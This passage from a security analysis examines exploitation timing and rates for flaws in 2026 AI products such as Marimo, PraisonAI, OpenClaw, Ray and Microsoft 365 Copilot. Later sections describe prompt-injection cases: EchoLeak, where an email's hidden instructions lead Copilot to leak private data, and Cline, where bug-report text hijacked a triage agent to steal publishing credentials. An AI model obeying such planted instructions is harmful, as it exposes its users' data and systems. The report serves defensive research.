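Few real servers were open to attack. Raj and colleagues tried to open the terminal without logging in at 186 internet-reachable Marimo addresses, and 30 (16%) accepted the connection. They ran no commands, because that would have been unauthorised access. They estimate that "tens, or perhaps hundreds" of servers were open in total. Bitsight's *CVE-2026-39987 Details*, based on the firm's own internet scans, also shows 30 exposed systems, 23 of them in the United States. The matching totals may be a coincidence, and some of the 30 in the first study were the same machine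 on different ports.

Still, real break-ins are quite plausible. Sysdig thinks the first intruder was working through a list of targets, and a list that included Sysdig's decoys would probably include some of those servers too. A small research team might never notice such a theft and would have little reason to announce it.

### A scanner looking for PraisonAI

The PraisonAI flaw, CVE-2026-44338, is a default setting that left the login check off in an older server program included with the framework. Any visitor could list the configured agents and run them, but only on the job the owner had set up, because the server ignored the visitor's message. An attacker could therefore run up the owner's bill with a model provider or trigger the job's side effects, such as sending messages. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.3, compared with 9.3 for Marimo's.

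Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, reports that the advisory was published at 13:56 UTC on 11 May and that the first matching request arrived at 17:40, 3 hours and 44 minutes later. It came from a scanner identified as "CVE-Detector/1.0", which made two passes eight minutes apart, each of about 70 requests in 50 seconds. The first pass looked for common web server mistakes. The second looked for agent software, including PraisonAI, and requested the list of agents without logging in, but did not try to start them. Clark suggests that the operator was compiling a list of vulnerable servers for later use. The report describes the targets as "internet-exposed instances" but doesn't count them or exposed PraisonAI servers, and it mentions no victim. The data came from Sysdig's own sensors, so the targets were presumably decoys.

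The scanner used the flaw only in a narrow sense, by requesting a page that should have required a login. It obtained at most a list of agents, and most of its requests had nothing to do with PraisonAI. A scanner that tries dozens of common agent addresses might have been making the same request before the advisory. This one also requested a PraisonAI version file, so its author clearly had the product in mind, but Clark does not report whether it had sent requests before 11 May.

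The larger problem is that Clark counts from when the advisory entered GitHub's central database, three days after the CVE entry came out. GCVE (2026) shows that the CVE entry was published at 13:35 UTC on 8 May, with a link to the project's own advisory. Within 40 minutes, CISA had marked the flaw as having a public proof of concept, citing that advisory. Counted from the CVE entry, the wait was 76 hours.

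The interval measured for Marimo may be too short for the same reason, although its CVE entry came nearly ten hours after the attack. The 21:50 start time is also when GitHub's central database published the advisory, and the project's own page may have been public earlier that day. The interval could also be too long, because Sysdig set up its Marimo decoys only after the advisory and could have missed an earlier attack.

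| | Marimo | PraisonAI |
|---|---|---|
| CVE entry | 9 April, 17:16 UTC | 8 May, 13:35 UTC |
| Entry in GitHub's database | 8 April, 21:50 UTC | 11 May, 13:56 UTC |
| First reported event | 9 April, 07:31 UTC | 11 May, 17:40 UTC |
| Wait, as reported | 9 hours 41 minutes | 3 hours 44 minutes |
| Wait from earliest dated publication | 9 hours 41 minutes | 76 hours |
| Visitor | A person, after a scripted test | An automated scanner |
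| Taken from the decoy | Fake credentials | At most a list of agents |
| Exposed servers | 30 of 186 sampled | No count |
| CISA listing | 23 April | None by October |

Later accounts soon lost the distinction between a scan and an attack. The Hacker News (2026) quoted the report's word "probing", but SecurityWeek's *Hackers Targeted PraisonAI Vulnerability Hours After Disclosure* called the requests "exploitation attempts". On 14 May a feed of exploited flaws added CVE-2026-44338, and GCVE now labels that entry "Successful Exploitation", at 70% confidence. An analyst using this data will find a confirmed case of fast exploitation, although the original report describes a scanner that moved on.

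### What the wait measures

An attacker needs time to notice a flaw, build an exploit and find a vulnerable server. Building an exploit for a memory error in a web browser may take a specialist weeks, but a missing login check leaves almost nothing to build. Marimo's attacker only had to connect, and anyone looking for PraisonAI only had to request a page. The intervals in these two cases therefore measure how often attackers read advisories and how quickly they scan.

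That makes both cases poor evidence that AI has sped up exploit writing, although both original reports mention AI in their explanations. Clark cites Zero Day Clock for the claim that attackers can now use AI to turn patches into exploits within minutes. PraisonAI's attackers didn't need to study a patch, because the advisory stated that the login check was off. AI may well help attackers read hundreds of advisories a day and pick out the ones that are easy to exploit, but neither report has evidence of that. A simple program that watches GitHub's database for phrases like "missing authentication" could do much of this.

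The waits are a reasonable guide to how soon attackers exploit missing login checks, provided that somebody attacks at all, but they don't apply to flaws that take real work to exploit.

### The waits that nobody reports

Cases like these become public only if a security firm builds a decoy of the product, the decoy records an attack attempt, and the firm thinks the result is worth a blog post. Each step favours fast cases. A firm has little reason to announce that its decoy ran for a month and attracted no attackers.

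Clark lists Langflow, Marimo, PraisonAI and the model server LMDeploy as examples of exploitation within hours. Sysdig doesn't say in its reports on Marimo and PraisonAI how many other products its researchers imitated. If they set up decoys for 10 flaws, four fast cases would mean that attackers quickly went after 40% of them, but if they did so for 100, it would be 4%. Even the true percentage would apply only to flaws that looked attractive enough to deserve a decoy.

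The same selection can produce an apparent trend. Sysdig presents Marimo's wait of 9.7 hours as less than half of Langflow's 20, and PraisonAI's 3.7 hours was less than half of Marimo's. But if waits for this kind of flaw always followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 hours, the shortest of *n* waits would average 40/*n* hours, which is 20 hours for two flaws, 10 for four and under 4 for eleven. A firm that published each new record would then report something close to the actual series, even though attackers got no faster. The 40-hour mean is invented, and Sysdig may not choose its cases this way, but three falling numbers aren't enough to rule it out. The numbers also measure different things, since PraisonAI's is the time to a scan.

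The best check would be to find similar flaws in comparable tools where a decoy was running and caught nothing. Two later PraisonAI flaws are candidates. GitLab's *GHSA-fq2m-6wqh-x44g* (2026), published on 18 June, describes a part of the framework that let strangers run agents without logging in. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026), from 29 June, covers a command that generated servers with the login check off, which is almost the same defect as in May but with a score of 9.8. If the May scan reflects how attackers normally treat such flaws, scanners should have looked for these within hours too. A lack of reports would be inconclusive, because it could mean that nobody attacked or that nobody set up a decoy.

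The slower Langflow flaws come closest to a published counterexample. Three of them went 8 to 16 days without a recorded attack while VulnCheck or CrowdSec was monitoring, but unlike Marimo's flaw, none gave attackers immediate control of the server.

### Planning for the worst case

Someone who runs a notebook on the public internet could fairly reply that none of this matters, because one attacker stole credentials from a decoy within ten hours of an advisory and a defender has to plan for what can happen. The advisory came out at 10:50 in the evening in London and the attacker arrived at 8:31 the next morning, before many European administrators would have started work.

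This reply is right for cheap precautions. Suppose that patching tonight instead of next week costs €1,000 in overtime, and a break-in would cost €100,000. Patching tonight is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in during that week is above 1%, so the decision is the same whether the true figure is 4% or 40%. But suppose the only safe option is to shut down a service that customers use, at a cost of €20,000. The threshold is then 20%, and the two figures lead to opposite decisions. An administrator with dozens of critical advisories in the queue also needs to know how the probabilities differ, because assuming that every vulnerability will be attacked as quickly as Marimo's gives no order in which to fix them.

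More decoys will eventually record a shorter wait than the fastest known case, and some attackers strike before any advisory exists. A plan that relies on patching within nine hours would fail against both. Keeping the server off the public internet protects it however quickly attackers move. marimo's *Security Announcement* lists the users who were probably safe, including anyone who had put their own login system in front of the notebook or had published it as an application that visitors could not edit.

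## The AI products exploited in the first half of 2026, and the many that were not

VulnCheck has published a count of the flaws in AI products that attackers exploited from January to June 2026. The number of flaws disclosed in such products is harder to establish, because different organisations' counts can differ by a factor of six or more.

### What attackers went after

Of the 495 flaws VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026, it classed 28 (5.7%) as flaws in AI products. Larger categories included content management systems (163 flaws), network edge devices (68), operating systems (44) and server software (40), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). The AI total is close to that of server software, although most of the AI products are less than four years old.

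VulnCheck names 18 products or makers, which fall into these types:

| Type | Names on the list |
|---|---|
| Agent builders and workflow tools | Langflow, Flowise, Dify, n8n, Budibase |
| Agent frameworks and ready-made agents | PraisonAI, OpenClaw |
| Gateways | LiteLLM |
| Model servers and interfaces to models | Ollama, InternLM, LoLLMs, Mintplex Labs, Comfy, Gradio |
| Tools for training and scaling models | MLflow, Ray |
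| Tool connectors | MCPJam Inspector |
| Hard to place | Majordomo |

Langflow accounts for seven of the 28 flaws, the most of any name on the list. VulnCheck's catalogue held eight Langflow flaws at the end of June, but one was from 2025. The other 17 names share 21 flaws, so at least 13 of them have only one each. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) describes the exploitation of a Langflow flaw as one of the first cases of an APT group, a skilled and persistent team of intruders, exploiting AI technology.

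The category's boundaries are unclear. Majordomo is probably the home-automation program of that name, which has little to do with language models. CISA listed Marimo's flaw in April, but Marimo is missing here, perhaps because VulnCheck files notebooks under developer tools. PraisonAI is included, but the only activity Sysdig described against it was a scan. Adding or removing a few entries would change the count of 28 by perhaps a tenth, which is small compared with the disagreement over the denominator.

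VulnCheck's own decoys picked up attacks on ten of the 28 flaws in AI products (36%), compared with 51 of the other 467 (11%). The firm evidently watches AI products more closely than most software, so its count for them is probably more complete than a rival's would be.

VulnCheck also compared how quickly attackers exploited flaws in its ten largest categories. It lists security tools, developer tools, device-management platforms and desktop applications as the faster ones, but not AI products. This doesn't fit well with the accounts of attacks within hours. The comparison even favored AI products, because about 11% of the 495 flaws had been public for more than four years and most AI products are too young to have flaws that old. But the AI category has only 28 flaws, and a quarter of them are in Langflow, where the time to exploitation ranged from a day to several months.

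### Why the counts of disclosed flaws disagree

Advisories have no field that marks a product as AI software, so counting the AI ones means searching for keywords and then deciding which results to keep. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, found 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language-model components. After researching the 133 affected packages, they found that 226 of the advisories concerned packages built for language models, 34 concerned packages often used alongside them, and 35 concerned unrelated software.

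The counts differ more for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to tools and data. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) started with 119 CVE entries dated up to February 2026 that matched the protocol's name or initials. Most used "MCP" for something else, such as chip packaging or a Linux driver, and after further checks 24 remained, 11 of them in MCP servers. TrendAI, part of the security firm Trend Micro, counted 95 CVEs in MCP servers for 2025 alone. The paper excluded entries with incomplete information and ones that mentioned the protocol only in passing, but that is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

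Broader definitions give much larger numbers. TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, or 4.42% of all CVEs that year. TrendAI's 2025 count for "agentic AI" is 263, about an eighth as many and up from 74 in 2024.

Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026) gives the most useful figure for 2026, 935 flaws in AI and language-model services in the second quarter. That is ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025, which must therefore have had about 93. TrendAI's broad count averages more than 500 a quarter for 2025, nearly six times as many, so Kaspersky clearly used a narrower definition.

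### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own computers, where it can run commands, read files, control a browser and answer messages on services such as Telegram and Slack. It took its present name on 29 January 2026 and became very popular within weeks, and security researchers began studying it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts 73 advisories up to 16 February, another 150 by the end of that month, and 247 more by 15 April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 602 a month later.

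Many OpenClaw flaws had no CVE number. Gooding (2026) reported in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* that the project had more than 200 advisories by March and that only some had one. According to daily.dev's summary of that article (2026), VulnCheck tried to claim 170 unnumbered advisories at once, and MITRE, which operates the CVE Program, refused. VulnCheck has since numbered at least some OpenClaw flaws individually, including one in June (GCVE, *CVE-2026-53806*, 2026). VulnCheck therefore influences both the count of disclosed flaws, by numbering them, and the count of exploited flaws, by deciding which ones qualify.

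By early June, OpenClaw had 401 CVEs. Eleven had a known public exploit, and none was in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (RadicalNotion, *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*). At least 200 OpenClaw advisories still had no CVE number.

VulnCheck's list of exploited products includes OpenClaw but gives no count for it. Langflow accounts for seven of the 28 exploited flaws and each of the other 16 names for at least one, which leaves at most five for OpenClaw. VulnCheck therefore knew of between one and five exploited OpenClaw flaws, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the 401 CVEs and 0.2% to 0.8% of the 602 advisories.

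Zhang and colleagues cite research that found tens of thousands of exposed agents open to attack, so a shortage of targets does not explain such a low share. The nature of the flaws explains more of it. Of the 446 advisories that Zhang and colleagues could match to source code, 12 were Critical, 134 High and 300 Medium or Low. Suwansathit and colleagues place 119 of the 470 earlier advisories in the parts that receive chat messages and 77 in the filter that decides which commands the agent may run. To exploit one of those flaws, an attacker usually must already be able to message or influence the agent, which makes them much less useful than a flaw that lets any visitor run code on a Langflow server.

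Attackers also had an easier way to attack OpenClaw users, who can install "skills", add-ons written by other people. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that found more than 300 malicious skills. Attacks through these skills don't require a flaw in OpenClaw, so they don't appear in counts of exploited CVEs.

The 602 advisories are not 602 separate opportunities for attackers either. OpenClaw connects to 15 messaging services, each with its own code for checking senders, and Suwansathit and colleagues trace the flaws there to one recurring mistake, trusting sender details that users can change. Publishing an advisory for every instance of a mistake lowers the exploited share for the project's whole category without making anyone safer. The small MCP set from He and colleagues shows the opposite pattern, with 21 of 24 flaws rated High or Critical, presumably because milder ones are less likely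 to get a CVE entry.

### The share that attackers exploited

Kaspersky's announcement gives no figure for the first quarter of 2026, but according to its full report the number keeps growing every quarter, so the first quarter was below the second quarter's 935. The lower limit is the 93 or so from late 2025 plus OpenClaw's first-quarter CVEs. Kaspersky counts over 200 OpenClaw CVEs in the second quarter, which leaves up to about 200 of the 401 for the first. The half-year total is therefore between roughly 1,230 and 1,870.

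For agent software alone, the closest starting point is TrendAI's count of 263 CVEs in 2025. If products other than OpenClaw kept to that pace, they had about 130 flaws in the first half of 2026. If their CVE count grew as fast as in the previous year, they had about 470. Adding OpenClaw's flaws gives a total of 530 to 870. Agent builders, frameworks and connectors account for 14 to 18 of the 28 on VulnCheck's exploited list.

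| What counts as the class | Disclosed, first half of 2026 | Exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky's AI and language-model services | 1,230 to 1,870 | 28 | 1.5% to 2.3% |
| The same without OpenClaw | 830 to 1,470 | 23 to 27 | 1.6% to 3.3% |
| The same with OpenClaw and 200 of its unnumbered advisories | 1,430 to 2,070 | 28 | 1.4% to 2.0% |
| TrendAI's broad definition, at its 2025 share of all CVEs | about 1,590 | 28 | 1.8% |
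| Agent builders, frameworks and connectors | 530 to 870 | 14 to 18 | 1.6% to 3.4% |
| OpenClaw alone | 401 | 1 to 5 | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| All software | about 36,000 | 495 | 1.4% |

The row that includes unnumbered advisories may count some of them twice, because Kaspersky's database also draws on GitHub's. Except for the OpenClaw-only row, every AI row shows a rate between one and about two and a half times the rate for all software. A reasonable estimate for agent software is 2%, with a plausible range of 1.5% to 3%. Attackers may be somewhat more interested in this software than in the average product, but the difference in rates is small enough that a change of definition could remove it.

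As with the ratio for all software, some of the exploited flaws became public in earlier years. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 47.7% of the 884 flaws it added in 2025 had 2025 CVE numbers. If about half of the 28 AI flaws were also new, only 13 or so belong to the 2026 group, and Kaspersky's row drops to between 0.7% and 1.1%. But attackers have had little time to exploit the 2026 group. In VulnCheck's data for all software, 39% of exploited flaws had evidence of exploitation within 31 days and 70% within a year, so about half of the eventual cases may still be missing. These two errors are about the same size and roughly cancel, so 2% is a fair guess for the share of AI flaws exploited at any time. If AI flaws follow the same timing, 0.6% to 0.9% would be exploited within 31 days, compared with a little under 0.6% for all software.

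The average also combines flaws of very different severity. EngineerIT (2026), which ran Kaspersky's announcement under the same title, lists 119 of the 935 flaws as Critical. Even if all 28 exploited flaws had been Critical and new that quarter, no more than 24% of the Critical flaws would have been exploited. By Zero Day Clock's figures, about 2.7% of Critical flaws in all software were exploited within 90 days. The rate for Critical flaws in agent software probably lies in the wide range between these two figures.

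### What nobody was placed to count

VulnCheck's own decoys may have a large effect on the estimate. If nobody else had reported the ten flaws that VulnCheck saw attacked on its decoys, the list would have had only 18 flaws without the decoys, and the share in Kaspersky's row would have been 1.0% to 1.5%. That is an extreme case, but some exploitation must also go unrecorded because attackers use flaws in products that nobody imitates. Recorded Future (2026) identified 215 actively exploited CVEs in a report published in September, presumably for the same half-year, which is less than half of VulnCheck's 495. If observers detect only half of the exploited flaws in AI products, the true share in Kaspersky's row is 3.0% to 4.6%.

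OpenClaw shows why the missing half is believable. A honeypot could record attacks on the agent's gateway, which accepts network connections and accounts for 121 of the 470 advisories. It would not record an attack that arrives as a chat message to someone's personal assistant. If all the known exploited flaws were in the gateway, they would be 0.8% to 4.1% of its advisories.

The record of disclosed flaws is also incomplete. GitHub's staff published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May, more than five times their usual monthly number, but still could not keep up, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). Other flaws may never reach a catalogue. In July, Padilla tested 414 live MCP servers on the internet and found 68 flaws worth reporting, about one for every six servers (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Some of those servers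 must be one operator's private service rather than a product that others install, and a flaw there has no obvious reason to get a CVE number.

Unseen attacks make the estimate too low, and uncounted flaws make it too high. Unseen attacks are the bigger worry for a defender, because attackers may be exploiting a flaw that has not been numbered.

### Since July

VulnCheck has not updated its count for AI products, but it added four more Langflow flaws in the six weeks to 11 August, more than twice the pace of the first half.

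Disclosures also increased. Kaspersky counted about 5,000 Critical flaws across all software in the third quarter, 2.5 times as many as a year earlier, according to Lenta.ru's *Искусственный интеллект пришел на помощь хакерам* (2026). Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) find in *SoK* that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026 and that a growing share were High or Critical.

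VulnCheck's next half-year count will test the 2% estimate. If flaws in AI products stay at 935 a quarter, 2% would mean about 37 AI flaws newly listed as exploited between July and December. A count of 28 would put the share at 1.5%, close to the rate for all software, and 60 would put it above 3%.

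## Ray and Microsoft 365 Copilot: flaws without a clear patch date or a visible attack

Estimates like the 2% for AI products assume that a flaw became public on a known date, that users could install a fix, and that somebody would notice an attack. These assumptions don't fit two cases well: a disputed flaw in Ray, a tool that spreads AI workloads across many machines, and EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's hosted assistant Copilot.

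### The flaw that Ray's maker disputed

Ray is an open-source program for running large computing jobs, such as training a model, on a cluster of machines. A user submits a job through a web dashboard, and the cluster runs whatever the job contains. The dashboard required no login, so anyone who could reach it could run programs on the cluster. This flaw, CVE-2023-48022, has a CVSS score of 9.8. The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) found it on 22 August 2023, told Ray's maker, Anyscale, six days later, and published its advisory on 27 November.

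Around the time of Bishop Fox's private report, the researcher Bryce Bearchell also sent two reports about the missing login to a bug-bounty platform owned by Protect AI. The platform closed them because Anyscale considered the behaviour intended. On 16 November Protect AI published other Ray flaws along with a Metasploit module that used the missing login, though it did not call the missing login a vulnerability. Working attack code was therefore public 11 days before Bishop Fox's advisory.

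In *Update on Ray CVEs* (30 November 2023), Anyscale announced that it had fixed four of five reported flaws and would not treat the fifth as a flaw. It argued that Ray is built to run code that people send it, so its security boundary lies outside the cluster and users must keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. Anyscale had not added a login because it feared users would trust it too much, but it agreed to build one later as an extra layer.

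The argument is coherent, but users are protected only if they know about the condition and meet it. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, from March 2024, points out that common deployment templates made the dashboard listen on every network interface. The industry experts Oligo asked had not heard of the CVE.

Oligo named the attacks ShadowRay. It found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of them running cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave the intruders remote control. The machines also held database passwords, model-provider keys and tokens for payment accounts. These servers belonged to real organisations, unlike the targets in Sysdig's reports.

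Oligo sells software that monitors programs as they run, so it gains when customers distrust scanners. But Anyscale's reply, *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, did not contest the attacks. It refers to "misconfigured" clusters and offers a tool for checking whether a cluster is exposed. Anyscale added that the flaw did not affect the clusters it hosts for customers, which already required a login.

### Eight days, 86 days or never

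In the earliest break-in Oligo could date, attackers installed a miner on 21 February 2024. Oligo's report also gives 5 September 2023 as the first evidence of an attack, because public scanning data showed that the address involved had been accepting connections on the relevant port since then. An open port doesn't prove a break-in, and Oligo writes only that the breach "might have started" before disclosure. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, cites Oligo but gives September 2023 as the date the campaign was first seen, without that caveat.

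The listing dates are also inconsistent. Exploit Intel's vulnerability tracker page, *CVE-2023-48022*, shows that VulnCheck added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on 26 March 2024. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) showed no KEV listing in May 2026, but it was apparently referring to CISA's catalogue.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Anyscale, 28 August 2023 | Open port, 5 September 2023 | 8 |
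| Bishop Fox's advisory, 27 November 2023 | Open port, 5 September 2023 | −83 |
| Metasploit module, 16 November 2023 | First dated miner, 21 February 2024 | 97 |
| Bishop Fox's advisory, 27 November 2023 | First dated miner, 21 February 2024 | 86 |
| NVD entry, 28 November 2023 | VulnCheck listing, 26 March 2024 | 119 |
| First version with an optional login, 26 November 2025 | First dated miner, 21 February 2024 | −644 |
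| NVD entry, 28 November 2023 | CISA listing | None by May 2026 |

The 86-day figure is the best supported of these, but even it is an upper limit, because Oligo was looking at clusters in early 2024 and could easily have missed attacks from December.

The −644-day row shows how one flaw can distort a series that counts from the patch date, as Mandiant's does. Ray had nothing resembling a patch for two years, so an analyst has to either drop the flaw or record a large negative number. In a sample of 100 flaws, including it would lower the mean by more than six days, about as much as Mandiant's mean changed between 2024 and 2025. There is no sign that Mandiant counted it, but a few such cases could produce a trend by themselves.

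### The second campaign and the slow arrival of a login

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports a second campaign, which Oligo discovered in early November 2025. Different attackers were using the same flaw to mine cryptocurrency, steal credentials and search for more Ray clusters from the ones they already controlled. They kept their scripts on GitLab until it removed the account on 5 November, then moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the campaign could have begun in September 2024. They also found signs that a language model had written some of the scripts, but the attackers got in with exploit code that was already public.

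The report lists more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The total includes some honeypots, and Lumelsky and Elbaz say only that "a portion" of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised, so it can't be turned into a rate of exploitation. Still, the number of targets grew after the flaw, the exploit code and the first attacks were all public, whereas it usually falls once a vendor releases a fix.

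Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, let administrators require a secret token but left this off by default. The same day, VulnCheck assigned a new CVE number to the insecure default. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that VulnCheck withdrew it six days later at MITRE's request, because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and the new number conflicted with the one from 2023. But the 2023 entry, which describes the same behaviour, remains with the label "Disputed".

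According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for clusters on a single machine. An administrator who starts a cluster by hand without first creating a token still gets an open cluster, with a warning. According to the development version's documentation, the default will extend to every cluster from 2.61, but servers that never upgrade will stay open.

CISA did list a different Ray flaw in 2026. Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page could run commands on a developer's computer if an older version of Ray was running there. Ray's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0 and published a full write-up with a demonstration. CISA listed it 264 days later, on 17 August 2026, and gave federal agencies three days to act. Saglam does not say when attacks began.

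So CISA listed the Ray flaw that users could fix by upgrading, but in May it still had not listed the one exploited in two reported campaigns. This may be because CISA requires a reasonable mitigation, although closing the dashboard to the internet would seem to qualify. It may also be that nobody at CISA went back to the case. In the official CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022*, CISA rated exploitation as "poc" on 29 March 2024, meaning that exploit code exists but attacks are not confirmed. Oligo had described hundreds of compromised clusters that same week.

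### How a dispute hides a flaw from scanners

A dependency scanner checks the software packages a company uses against a database of advisories and warns if an installed version is in an affected range. In early 2024 this lookup failed for Ray because Google's open-source vulnerability database (OSV) had no entry for the flaw. Oligo expected many scanners that did have the entry to suppress it, since they ignore disputed CVEs. OSV now has an entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), but it includes a field marking the dispute, so a tool can still filter it out. Red Hat opened its own tracking entry, *CVE-2023-48022 ray* (2025), in August 2025, 20 months after the CVE.

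Advisories also disagree about which versions are affected. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) names versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two that Bishop Fox examined. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) covers everything up to 2.49.2 and lists no solution. Ray added optional token login in 2.52.0, so a scanner that uses GitLab's range would not flag releases between 2.49.2 and 2.52.0, even though they have no token login.

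The NVD also classes the flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf, but the actual defect is a missing login check. The mislabeling probably happened because Bishop Fox swapped the numbers of two Ray flaws in the first version of its advisory, which it corrected a week later. Estimates of how often attackers exploit missing login checks will omit one of the best-documented cases if they rely on NVD categories.

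Better data would solve only part of the problem. A scanner that handled the entry correctly would warn every Ray user, including the many whose clusters are on closed networks, and would have no fixed version to recommend. The danger depends on whether strangers can reach the dashboard, which a list of installed packages can't show. Anyscale's checking tool tests this exposure directly, so it is more useful for this flaw than another database entry.

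Despite the dispute, VulnCheck listed the flaw, and Exploit Intel's copy from June 2026 shows an EPSS score of 0.92. A company that checked either source by CVE number would have had plenty of warning. But it first had to know that it ran Ray and that the CVE existed, and the scanner was meant to provide that information.

### EchoLeak and the absence of a patch window

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers a worker's questions by searching that person's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. If the recipient later asked a question that led Copilot to read the email, Copilot could pass private material to the outsider without the recipient clicking anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it became CVE-2025-32711.

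They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft changed its servers in May and published its advisory on 11 June, stating that customers had nothing to install and that it knew of no attacks on them.

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so one change protected every user before the flaw became public and left no unpatched copies for n-day attacks. There was therefore nothing for *F(t)* to measure after disclosure. Any exploitation of EchoLeak itself must have happened before June 2025, and a forecast of further exploitation made on the day of the advisory should have been close to zero. A variant that bypassed Microsoft's fix would be a new flaw with its own dates.

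Only Microsoft could investigate whether attacks happened earlier, because it has the servers and the logs, and outsiders can't run an old copy of Copilot as a decoy. A researcher could rent an account and fill a mailbox with false secrets, but this would only catch an attacker who chose that mailbox. The search was hard even for Microsoft, because the attack arrives as an email that Copilot reads during its normal work. Microsoft's statement is good evidence against a large campaign, which would have left many similar messages, but much weaker evidence against a theft from one company.

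CISA's catalogue can include flaws in hosted services. In February 2025 CISA listed a flaw in Microsoft Partner Center, a website for Microsoft's resellers, after Microsoft itself had marked it as exploited. The listing depended on Microsoft's willingness to confirm an attack on its own service. Without such confirmation from the vendor, a hosted flaw will normally appear in the data as unexploited, even if attackers have used it.

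### Prompt injection found in the wild

Researchers have found hostile instructions aimed at language models in many public places. In the broadest search, reported in April 2026, Google researchers looked for known injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. They used a language model to sort the matches and checked the results by hand. Much of what they found was harmless, such as pranks and notices telling AI systems to stay away, and some tried to promote a website in AI-written answers. Malicious instructions, including attempts to steal data or destroy files, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though few were sophisticated.

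The design suits public web pages but misses the route that EchoLeak used, because Common Crawl does not contain anyone's email or private documents. A search for known phrases will also miss new wording. The 32% refers to planted instructions, not to agents that followed them. A planted instruction is closer to an attempt than to a compromise, and a vague one, because the text may be aimed at any agent that reads it.

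In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, used its own records of web traffic to catalogue 22 ways in which real pages hid or phrased their instructions. One page, from December 2025, contained instructions meant to persuade an automated reviewer to approve a fraudulent advertisement. This is better evidence of criminal purpose than a phrase in an archive, since the page was already part of a scam, but it doesn't show that a reviewer followed the instructions.

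The clearest case with victims involves Cline, an AI coding assistant. Its developers had set up an agent to sort incoming bug reports, and the security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use the text of a report to take control of the agent and eventually obtain the project's publishing credentials. Khan published the finding on 9 February 2026, after the developers had not responded to warnings. On 17 February somebody used a stolen credential to release an altered version of Cline, which people downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before the developers withdrew it. Khan says that an attacker had found the demonstration of the flaw in a test project and used it against Cline.

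The attack began with the injection, then exploited ordinary weaknesses in the project's build system. The flaw was in the developers' own automation, so users had no vulnerable version to replace until the altered release appeared. Such a flaw does not fit naturally in a catalogue organised by product and version.

None of this has produced a clear prompt-injection entry in a KEV catalogue. The Langflow and Marimo flaws on CISA's list are defects in ordinary code. VulnCheck's published summary for the first half of 2026 names the AI products but not the individual flaws, so the flaws could include a borderline case, most plausibly in OpenClaw, which acts on messages from outsiders. Copilot is not among the 18 products named, and those that can be identified are all software that people install and run themselves.

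### Absent or unobserved

A dataset that marks each CVE as exploited or not would probably give the same "not exploited" label to EchoLeak, to a minor flaw that attackers ignored, and to a prompt injection that succeeded undetected. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities also omitted Ray, at least until May 2026, even though attackers had compromised hundreds of clusters.

How much a lack of reports should reassure a forecaster depends on *d*, the chance that exploitation produces a public report. If *p* is the probability of exploitation before anyone looks, the probability that attackers have used a flaw with no reports is

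*p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)*

For a missing login check in a popular program that several firms imitate with decoys, *d* might be 0.9. If *p* is 2% and nobody reports an attack, the probability then falls to 0.2%. For a prompt injection that leaks one company's files, *d* might be 0.02, and with the same *p* the probability falls only to 1.96%. Both values of *d* are guesses, but no plausible correction would bring them close together.

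The same problem affects the base rates. Suppose a fifth of the flaws in an AI category are in hosted services whose vendors fixed them before disclosure. Removing those flaws raises a measured exploitation rate from 2% to 2.5%, and the remaining flaws are the only ones administrators have to patch. Kaspersky's count of flaws in "AI services" may include some of these hosted flaws. The measured rate is also too low if a disputed flaw that attackers do exploit, such as Ray's, is missing from both the exploited count and the total.

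A forecaster can handle part of this by recording a third value, "unobserved", for flaws where no decoy, vendor or victim could have provided evidence of an attack. This requires knowing who was monitoring which product and from what date, which security firms rarely publish. CrowdSec's dated detection rules for Langflow are an exception. For prompt injection, a vendor would need to state which logs it searched, for what pattern and over what period, not just that it knows of no affected customers.

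## The cohttp fix and other cases of AI turning disclosures into exploits

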